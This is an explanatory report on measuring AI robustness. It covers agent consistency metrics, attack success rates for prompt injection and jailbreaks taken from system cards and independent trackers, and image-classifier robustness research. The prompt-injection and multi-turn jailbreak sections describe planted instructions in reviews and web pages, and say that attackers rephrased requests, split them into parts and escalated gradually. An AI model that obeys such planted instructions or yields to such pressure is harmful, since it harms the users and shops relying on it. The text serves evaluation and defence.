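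An online shop might use an agent to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. "Cancel my order" and "I've changed my mind about the lamp" should lead to the same result. The agent should refuse to explain how to use stolen card numbers, even if a customer keeps asking under different pretexts. If a product review contains hidden instructions for AI agents to pay refunds into a stranger's account, the agent should ignore them. If it handles a request correctly once, it should do so again when the request is repeated.

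| Goal | Target | Perturbation | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a reworded question | Share of tasks solved | Other wordings with the same meaning | Spread in accuracy across wordings |
| Refusal under pressure | Refusal of a harmful request | A user's attempts to get round the refusal | Attack success rate |
| Resistance to planted instructions | The user's task, with no unauthorised actions | Instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent reads | Attack success rate, and tasks solved under attack |
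| Consistency over repeated runs | Result of the same task | Chance differences between runs | Share of tasks solved on every one of k runs |

Security researchers use "jailbreak" to mean an attempt to get round a refusal, and "indirect prompt injection" to mean an instruction planted in material that a model reads.

Consistency over repeated runs is a borderline case of robustness. Nobody changes the input, but a shop owner whose agent fails every tenth time for no visible reason would probably call it fragile. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency and robustness as separate parts of reliability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also separates the two, and divides robustness into resistance to attacks, infrastructure failures, changes in the operating environment and reworded instructions.

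### Measuring rewording and repetition

Testers measure the effect of wording by writing several versions of each task and comparing the scores. Suppose the shop's agent solves 80% of the tasks in their original wording, and 82%, 80%, 78%, 75% and 65% in five rewordings. The spread between the highest and lowest scores is 17 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, and cap the result at 1. The five rewordings average 76%, so the agent scores 76/80 = 0.95.

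Both figures are correct, but a shop whose customers happen to write like the last version will get 65%, and a score of 0.95 doesn't show that. The spread tends to grow as testers try more wordings, so a spread over five wordings isn't comparable with one over fifty. Neither measure shows whether the agent solves the same tasks each time.

For repeated runs, researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves on all k. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, and the runs are independent, then

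pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 99.999%

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can try five versions of some code and keep one that works. The shop needs pass^k, because five customers with the same request each get one run, and all of them want the right refund.

The figure of 59% assumes that all tasks are equally hard. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth has the same average accuracy, 90%, but its pass^5 is also 90%. The shop would much prefer this agent, since it could send the tenth kind of task to its staff.

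Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a score they call outcome consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, then average over all tasks. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds in half of its runs, 0.64 if it succeeds in 90% of them, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so an agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect score.

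### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used categories from safety engineering in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cars to divide an agent's reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

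The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used its airline tasks, which involve refunds and booking changes.

The researchers ran each task five times. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where they could, but small differences remained because of how servers do the arithmetic. They also had another language model write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the format of data, but they did not test attacks. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

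Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some were much more sensitive to rewording than others. For the shop, this suggests that a customer's phrasing may cause more trouble than a database that times out.

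Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than earlier models' was. But on GAIA it is no better at indicating which answers are wrong, and the shop would need that information to decide which cases to pass to its staff.

The slow rise in overall reliability depends partly on how the researchers weighted its parts. Solving the same tasks on each run, taking the same steps, and using similar amounts of time and money each count for one-ninth of the total. An agent that always issued the right refund but looked up orders by different routes would therefore lose points, even though the routes would matter only to an auditor and not to a customer. The finding that agents often fail tasks they have solved before is more solid because it doesn't depend on the weights.

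The evidence from τ-bench also comes from few tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26, and each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The team also used just one agent program for each benchmark and says that others could give quite different results.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They suggest that organisations require agents to meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before leaving the trial phase, with stricter levels for agents that act without human review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it potentially unacceptable if it acts alone. They don't propose numbers for the minimum levels.

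### One attack or a hundred

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker achieves a stated aim, such as getting the shop's agent to pay a stranger. If every attempt has the same independent chance p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model resists 99% of single attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

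Real attempts aren't independent. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. They were probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks worked 10% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest, one attempt would succeed 1% of the time on average, but the success rate would level off at 10% however many attempts attackers made. The formula can also underestimate the risk, since an attacker who learns from failures may do better than one who repeats the same attack. So testers should measure success after many attempts instead of calculating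 it from one.

The number of attempts an attacker can realistically make depends on the attack. Someone attempting a jailbreak can keep trying until the company blocks the account, while planting text once on a web page that 10,000 agents read gives the attacker 10,000 attempts. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 20 agents would obey the planted text, although if the agents are copies of one model, nearly all might resist or nearly all might comply.

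Planted instructions already exist on the open web. Google's researchers found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Other planted instructions were pranks or harmless requests. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

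An attack success rate should also come with a measure of how useful the agent is. AgentDojo, a benchmark for planted instructions that *Defining AI Agents* describes, reports how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker gets the intended result. One agent might complete 80 of 100 tasks normally and 70 under attack, with four successful attacks. Another might stop work whenever it reads anything that looks like an instruction. No attack on it would succeed, but it might complete only 30 tasks, too few to be useful.

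### Pressure over several messages

A test of refusal can use a single message or a whole conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested 15 models from five companies both ways, using 30,090 single messages and 1,456 conversations. In the conversations, testers rephrased requests after a refusal, split them into harmless-looking parts or escalated gradually.

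| Model | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning mode | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages but clearly worse in conversations, so a buyer who saw only the single-message results might pick the wrong model for a chat service. Settings also mattered, as Grok's rate in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5% with its reasoning mode on. SC Media calls all of these attacks prompt injections, although they came from the user, so readers have to check which goal a published figure refers to.

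Cisco proposes that staff review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points before deployment, and eight of the 15 models exceeded that limit. This is one of the few explicit pass marks in the field, but it only makes sense together with a limit on the rates themselves. GPT-5.4, with a gap of 22 points, would go to review, while a model that failed against 60% of single-message attacks and 70% of attacks spread over a conversation would not, although it would be far easier to attack.

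### What the system cards report

AI companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, which accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a "Robustness" chapter that covers prompt injection and both static and multi-turn jailbreaks. It has no section on rewording or repeated runs. Five weeks later, the "Robustness" chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) no longer listed static jailbreaks. Static jailbreak tests may have stopped being informative, since OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) had already reported that the company's latest models had "saturated" commonly used robustness evaluations, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

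Anthropic organises the same material differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, puts prompt injection under "agentic safety", next to the malicious use of agents. The company reports that Opus 5.5 performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but adds that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. As an agent, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. The new model therefore seems more robust when judged on prompt injection but less robust when judged on refusals.

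Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak than older ones. As thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that these two models' resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

Test results for planted instructions vary widely, even among models from one company. The table combines results for Claude models from The Decoder, two VentureBeat articles, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

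| Model | Test | Counted over | Success without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older test | 1 attempt | 4.7% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | Each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
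| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, newer test | 1 attempt | 0.2% | Not given |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, newer test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | Not given |

Opus 4.6 appears invulnerable when writing code but very vulnerable when operating a screen. On one attempt, Opus 4.5 scored 4.7% and Opus 5 scored 0.2%, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the figures come from different tests. According to TechFeed, Gray Swan's newer test contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and replaced one on which Claude models had almost reached the maximum score. The fair comparison for Opus 5 is with Opus 4.8, which scored 0.5% and 5.5% on the newer test.

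Comparisons between companies are harder still. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score on which higher is better, as VentureBeat explains. It tested only one route into the model, using attacks it already knew. Subtracting the score from 100% would not make it comparable to Anthropic's attack success rate, because the two figures come from different attacks on different kinds of task.

Results from one shared test are more useful. Schneier quotes results from Gray Swan's newer test, in which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But Anthropic helped develop the test and published the results, so an independent check was desirable.

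Gray Swan has since started a public tracker, which it says it funds independently. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Anthropic's models were close behind Gemini. These results support Anthropic's claim that its models are among the most resistant, but no longer support its claim that they rank first.

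### A model without a domain of use

Engineers can name the streets an automated shuttle will drive on, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses in advance. Users bring it tasks the developer never thought of, and companies connect it to tools the developer has never seen. Any benchmark therefore estimates performance only on its own mixture of tasks. The correct response can also depend on where the model is used. A request for code that exploits a security flaw may be legitimate at a security firm, but a shop's agent has no reason to fulfil it.

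The shop can test its deployed agent for robustness even if nobody can sensibly call the general-purpose model behind it robust. The agent has a domain of use, say orders and refunds of up to €100 in three languages, so the shop can answer Tamponi and colleagues' two questions of what should be robust and to what. Its staff could collect 200 real requests, reword them, run each version five times and plant instructions in test reviews.

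The difference between Opus 4.6's results in coding and on a graphical interface strongly supports this approach. The instructions given to a model matter too. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the model handled harmful requests better in its own chat application, which adds safety instructions, than when developers accessed the model without those instructions.

But customers can still type anything into the chat window, so the range of possible inputs is as wide as before, even though the application's purpose is narrow. Testing also requires money and expertise, which a small shop may not have, and the shop would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

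The other response is to test the safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen what it reads, checks on its actions and requests for human approval. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards is a much better measure of a browser agent in use than the 31.5% without them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios with Opus 5. This is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

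Safeguards differ in quality, so a buyer should ask which ones the company tested. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Opus 4.5, its older safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Filters can also block legitimate work. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in its cyber safeguards and is still trying to reduce the false alarms.

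The strongest safeguards work even if nothing recognises the attack. If the shop's payment software can send a refund only to the card that paid for the order, and never more than the amount paid, then no planted instruction can send that money to a stranger, whatever the model does. A few lines of ordinary code can set this limit on the worst case. The right customer could still get an unjustified refund, so the shop still needs to test for rewording and consistency. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint similarly distinguishes a browser agent that can only summarise pages, which it considers low-risk, from one that can send emails or make payments.

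Tests of the bare model are still useful for anyone who can't rely on the vendor's safeguards. A company that downloads an open model, such as the Nvidia model with the 94.3% success rate, and runs it on its own computers has to supply its own safeguards. Published figures also help a shop decide which models to try before it has an application to test.

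## Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

If a speech recogniser that copes with street noise also tended to cope with Austrian vocabulary and with attacks, a vendor could run one general test and buyers could rely on the result. If robustness is a single property, models that do well under one change should do well under others, and a training method that helps against noise should also help with a new scanner. If each use needs its own test, the ranking of models should change from test to test, and protection against one change should do little for performance under another, or even make it worse. On the worst-case view, a guarantee covers every perturbation in the stated set, but no others.

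Researchers have mostly tested these predictions on image classifiers, because so many finished models are available for comparison.

### Better models and more robust models

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered the photos artificially, such as by adding noise, simulating fog or making changes computed to fool the classifier. Others were natural shifts, which used unaltered photos from a different source. One natural test set, ImageNetV2, was built by repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set. People label the two sets about equally well, but classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2.

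Among 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on the original photos predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, very well. This is the strongest evidence for carry-over, because a developer who improves a model on familiar photos can expect it to improve on several unfamiliar sets.

But a model can improve on unfamiliar photos just by becoming better at recognising objects. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models. One falls from 80% on normal photos to 75% on shifted ones, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted photos, although it loses 14 points and the first loses only five. To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness as

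ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on normal photos and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones. The function β gives the acc₂ that a model with ordinary training usually reaches at the same acc₁. Researchers estimate β by fitting a line through the results of many such models.

Suppose one model gets 80% accuracy on normal photos and 75% on shifted ones, and a second gets 90% and 76%. Suppose also that ordinary models with 80% normal accuracy usually get 69% on the shifted photos, and those with 90% get 83%. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted photos minus the usual accuracy for ordinary models with the same normal accuracy, so it is 75 − 69 = 6 points for the first model and 76 − 83 = −7 points for the second. A buyer who expects only shifted photos should still choose the second model, because it makes fewer mistakes on them. Effective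 robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method protects against the shift or only improves accuracy in general.

By this measure, most methods for making models robust helped little or not at all on the natural test sets. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections of photos. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and one trained on 11,000 classes of ImageNet photos instead of 1,000 had 2.1. But a model trained on 300 million images had −0.23. In the best case, extra data narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

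Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found a similar result in a different setting, where developers train on data from several sources and test on a new one. Across seven datasets of this kind, ordinary training matched the best specialised methods when implemented carefully. Part of the apparent progress on robustness may therefore have come from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones.

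### Artificial blur and French shopfronts

Artificial tests are easy to run, because a computer can blur a million photos overnight. Taori and colleagues asked whether such tests can replace natural ones. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photos, and robustness to artificial corruptions was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For robustness to attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A developer who picked the model with the best score under noise and fog would therefore have learned very little about how it would do on the new photos.

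Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, objected that this conclusion was too broad, and built four new datasets to test it. One contains 1,000 photos that came out blurry when they were taken. Every method that helped with ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of artificial blur and other corruptions, also helped with these photos. Robustness to an artificial change can therefore carry over to a natural one, at least when the artificial change imitates the natural one.

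Of the other datasets, one contains artistic renditions, such as paintings, toys and embroidery, and another contains shopfronts from Google Street View. The table gives error rates for the same network trained in different ways. Each method adds altered photos to the training data. Speckle noise is the simplest alteration. Style transfer repaints photos in the style of artworks, AugMix combines simple edits at random, and DeepAugment passes photos through a second network whose internal values the researchers have disturbed.

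| Training | Normal photos | Artistic renditions | North American shopfronts | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

Three of the methods reduced errors on artistic renditions by five or six percentage points, and a combination of AugMix and DeepAugment reduced them by almost 11. None helped much with photos of shops in France, where error rates roughly doubled regardless of training. This is probably because the methods change textures and fine detail, which also differ between photos and paintings, whereas French shops differ in architecture. Using photos from an older camera hardly changed any model's error rate.

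The two research teams disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues limited their claim to the natural test sets available at the time. When they later analysed the artistic renditions, they also found that AugMix and DeepAugment helped, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped on every dataset. Both sets of results are evidence against using a single score for robustness.

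The renditions also show how easily researchers can mistake exposure to a kind of image for robustness to it. A large network that had trained on a billion Instagram images made errors on 24.2% of the renditions, compared with 57.5% for the same network without that training. But people post plenty of drawings and paintings on Instagram, so the network may have already seen similar images. Pretraining the smaller network on about 14 million labelled ImageNet photos, which excluded artworks, reduced its error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

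### Attacks of different kinds

In one case, carry-over follows from mathematics. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, notes that moving a classifier's nearest error further away in Euclidean distance provably makes it more robust to random noise. If the boundary between two classes is straight, noise of standard deviation σ pushes an input at distance r across it with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5, increasing r from 1 to 1.5 reduces that probability from 2.3% to 0.13%. No such proof exists for a change of hospital or country, because nobody can express those changes as a distance.

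Robustness can carry over poorly even from one attack to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks on the small CIFAR-10 photos against two attacks. The first can change every brightness value by up to 4 levels out of 255. The second can change the values by a total of 2,000 levels, so it can concentrate on a few pixels. They then let the attacker use whichever attack worked better on each photo.

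The network trained against the spread-out attack classified 71.0% of photos correctly under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose which attack to use. The network trained against the concentrated attack classified 66.2% correctly under that attack, 53.4% under the spread-out one, and 53.1% when the attacker could choose. Protection therefore carried over much better from the concentrated attack to the spread-out one than the reverse. A correlation between two test scores would not show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

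Training against both attacks raised accuracy to 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them. A network that matched each specialist would have reached at most 66.2%, about five points higher. A network trained against both the first attack and small rotations and shifts did similarly well, at 65.7%. But when the attacker combined the two, using a smaller rotation and smaller changes to the pixels, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Testing each perturbation separately would have missed this weakness, just as checking stability margins separately misses a cruise control that reacts both too strongly and too late.

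Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in some problems no classifier can resist both attacks. A version of such a problem with invented numbers shows why. A classifier has to answer "plus" or "minus" from 10,001 readings. The first reading is +1 or −1 and points to the right answer 90% of the time. Each of the others is almost pure noise, with an average of 0.02 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. But the sum of these 10,000 readings averages 200 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so it points to the right answer about 98% of the time.

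An attacker who may move every reading by 0.04 can turn the average sum from 200 to −200, but can't reverse the first reading. This attack defeats a classifier that relies on the sum. A classifier that relies on the first reading is defeated by an attacker who may change the readings by 2 in total, which is enough to turn the first from +1 to −1 but barely affects the sum. Combining the sum and the first reading doesn't help. The proof shows that every classifier, averaged over the two attacks, is wrong at least half the time, and so does no better than always answering "plus".

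### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The same problem, which Tramèr and Boneh took from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, is also the standard example used to argue that resistance to attack must reduce accuracy. With the numbers above, the most accurate classifier combines all the readings and is right about 99% of the time on normal data, but only about 7% of the time under the spread-out attack. A classifier that uses only the first reading is right 90% of the time with or without that attack. A developer therefore has to choose between using the weak readings to improve accuracy on normal data and ignoring them to resist the attack.

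Researchers disagree about whether the choice is unavoidable for real data. Tramèr and Boneh themselves caution that such problems are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that vulnerability is inevitable in practice. There is also good reason to doubt that the choice is unavoidable for photos, because people give the same correct label before and after an alteration too small to notice. A classifier that is right on both versions is therefore possible in principle, but developers may not be able to find one with the data and computing power they have.

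The loss in performance varies widely. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, training against attacks of up to 4 levels raised the error rate on normal photos from 7.9% to 25.1%, while the kidney cancer classifier described earlier lost only 0.006 of its AUROC. The amount of data may explain some of this variation. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, conclude from earlier studies that training against attacks can raise accuracy when data are scarce, by preventing overfitting, but is likely to lower it when data are plentiful.

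Training against attacks can also make the performance drop misleading. The network with the 25.1% error rate was wrong on 68.6% of the artistic renditions, a gap of 43.5 points. The ordinary network's gap was 56.0 points, so the defended network looks more robust by this measure, although it made more errors on both sets. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern with neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. On one set of videos, models trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those that shared a common network design were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues call the second comparison relative robustness, and argue that a useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

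Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. AugMix lowered the error rate on both normal photos and renditions. Calling a product "robust" therefore doesn't excuse poor accuracy on ordinary inputs unless the provider explains which change the product withstands and shows that the loss was necessary.

### Newer models that combine images and text

The models in these studies sort images into fixed classes. Vision-language models learn from enormous numbers of images paired with text, and many can answer questions about a picture. If varied training data produces general robustness, vision-language models should have it.

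Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 of these models on difficult images, including photos of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat labelled "dog". The models included versions of CLIP, a widely used model, that other researchers had trained further to resist attacks on pixels. These versions did worse than ordinary CLIP on the misleading labels and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photos that an older classifier got wrong. The study compares six such versions with three ordinary ones rather than matched pairs, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is consistent with the near-zero correlation from 2020 and suggests that protecting a model against pixel attacks can make it less robust to other changes.

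SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did best on nearly all the tests, including tasks in which the models had to outline objects or answer questions. This supports the idea that robustness carries over, since the same family led under very different changes. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data is the reason, but they did not test this by varying the data. They also did not adjust for SigLIP2's accuracy on normal images, so it may have led simply because it is a better model overall.

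In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found less agreement between tests. They altered images in 133 ways and asked 11 models multiple-choice questions about them. On the more visual of the two question sets, a severe loss of brightness lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild blur, like a view through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest setting. Testing only changes that look bad to a person would have missed some of the most damaging ones.

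Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on clean images reliably predicted its robustness. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly on clean images and lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 3.8% of the altered conditions. InternVL3.5-8B, which has twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 89.1% on clean images but had losses that large in 8.3% of the altered conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that larger models were more robust on most of their datasets. The two results could both hold if size helps within one design but matters less than the differences between designs. However, the InternVL models did not become steadily more robust as they got larger.

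Saxena and colleagues also removed the images. On their harder set of questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the image and about 24.4% without it, and altering the images did not lower its score on average. The model gained so little from the images that its steady score should not be called robust vision. Testing without the input is an easy way to check whether a model's score holds steady because it copes with the change or because it ignores the part that changed.

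The exposure problem is worse for models that learn from the open web. Web images already contain the kinds of blur, noise and compression used in ImageNet-C, so Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) designed six distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a photo as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models. Scores were close together near the top on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new distortions. Some of this variation may be due to difficulty rather than novelty, since the strongest distortions destroy so much of the picture that people or a standard model can only guess.

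Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people in a laboratory test on the new distortions. This is good evidence that some models can handle distortions they have probably never seen. It is weaker evidence that they can handle a new scanner or a French street, because each distorted photo still shows an object from the familiar ImageNet classes.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes another experiment, in which two vision-language models received extra training on images with misleading cues. Such cues usually accompany an answer without being a reason for it, like the metal tokens on Zech and colleagues' X-rays. As the number of different cues in training rose, both models got better at resisting kinds of cue that were not in the training set. They also got worse on ordinary images, which a test of misleading cues alone would not have revealed.

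For text, there is less evidence that robustness to one change carries over to another. Taori and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to artificial word substitutions carried over only partly to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues report that accuracy on normal text predicts accuracy on shifted text less well than accuracy on normal images predicts accuracy on shifted images. More recent results are consistent with this. In Cisco's tests, Gemini 3 Pro resisted attacks in a single message better than Nova Micro did, but resisted attacks over a whole conversation less well. For models that take both images and text, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically, and *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) notes that existing tests mostly challenge a model's perception rather than its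 reasoning. A model could pass them all and still reason badly when a picture contains something that looks relevant but isn't.

### A measure that doesn't use accuracy

Measuring effective robustness requires the correct labels and a large collection of ordinary models for comparison. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy-based measures of robustness lack a theoretical justification, and propose posterior agreement, a measure that needs no labels. It measures how far the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers (the "posterior") agree before and after a change.

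A simplified calculation illustrates the measure. Suppose a model gives a clear X-ray a 90% probability of tuberculosis and a blurred copy 80%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer and adding the results gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the blur had reduced the probability to 20%, the result would have been 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The result falls when the model becomes less confident, even if its most likely answer, and therefore its accuracy, stays the same. That may be why Carvalho and colleagues found that their measure distinguished between models better than accuracy did, both under attack and on data from new sources.

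The measure would suit a hospital that has thousands of images from a new scanner but no confirmed diagnoses. Without those diagnoses, it can't show whether a stable answer is correct, so the hospital would need to test accuracy separately. Researchers could also use the measure to compare a model's stability under blur and under attack on a common scale. They might find that the two are unrelated, since a common scale doesn't make one kind of robustness carry over to another.

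### When one test can stand in for another

Robustness to one change sometimes carries over to another. This is most likely when both changes disturb the same features of the input, as artificial and real blur do, or when one lies mathematically within the other. Better models trained on more varied data also tend to make fewer mistakes under many changes, which is valuable to a buyer even if researchers wouldn't count it as robustness. But no single benchmark can measure robustness as a whole, because models can rank differently under different changes, protection against one change can extend to a second without the reverse being true, and training against pixel attacks can make other failures more common.

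A developer who wants to replace an expensive test with a cheaper one therefore has to show that the replacement works for that particular pair of changes, and agreement between scores is not enough to show this. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to blur and artificial changes in brightness predicted performance on new sets of photos better than most other artificial tests. Yet models trained on those changes gained no substantial robustness on the new photos. A hospital could use brightness and blur tests to decide which of several models to try first, but it would still need to test a model on images from its own scanner before accepting it, particularly if the vendor had tuned the model to pass the brightness and blur tests.

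## Can a general standard say when a robustness goal has been met?

A hospital has to test a model on images from its own scanner. A standard for all AI systems can't identify that scanner or set the number of errors the hospital's doctors can tolerate, but it might still give the hospital a method for judging from its test results whether the model is robust enough. ISO/IEC 24029-3, the draft on statistical tests of neural networks, describes five such methods but doesn't specify numerical values for any of them.

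### Five methods and their pass marks

| Method | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance in normal conditions minus performance under a perturbation | Largest acceptable drop, which the developer chooses |
| Targeted tests | Share of tests that the system fails | Largest acceptable share, which the developer chooses |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that a perturbation breaks the requirement | Critical probability, which the developer chooses |
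| Separability | Estimated size of the smallest change that alters the answer | None, only a comparison between models |
| Curvature | How sharply the outputs bend as the inputs vary | None, only a comparison between models |

Three of the methods have a pass mark, which the developer has to choose before the assessment, taking into account the task, domain, use case and established good practice.

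The performance drop is useful when nobody can describe the perturbation exactly. To test how well a speech recogniser works on Austrian German, a developer needs only recordings from Germany, recordings from Austria and correct transcripts of both. The two sets should differ mainly in the variety of German. If the Austrian recordings were also made with cheaper microphones, the drop would combine the effects of the language variety and the microphones.

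Targeted tests suit perturbations that a computer can produce. ISO/IEC gives examples for software that reads text. Swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to a social media post, should not change the output. If the software judges whether a review is favourable, adding a friendly sentence should not make it noticeably less confident that the review is positive. Running thousands of these tests costs little because the developer only compares the outputs before and after each change, and nobody has to label the texts.

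The draft's rule for passing ignores the number of tests. A system passes if its measured failure rate is below the limit, with no allowance for chance. If the limit is 5%, a system that really fails 7% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of passing with 100 tests, but less than a one-in-a-hundred chance with 1,000. The rule therefore gives developers of weak systems a reason to run fewer tests.

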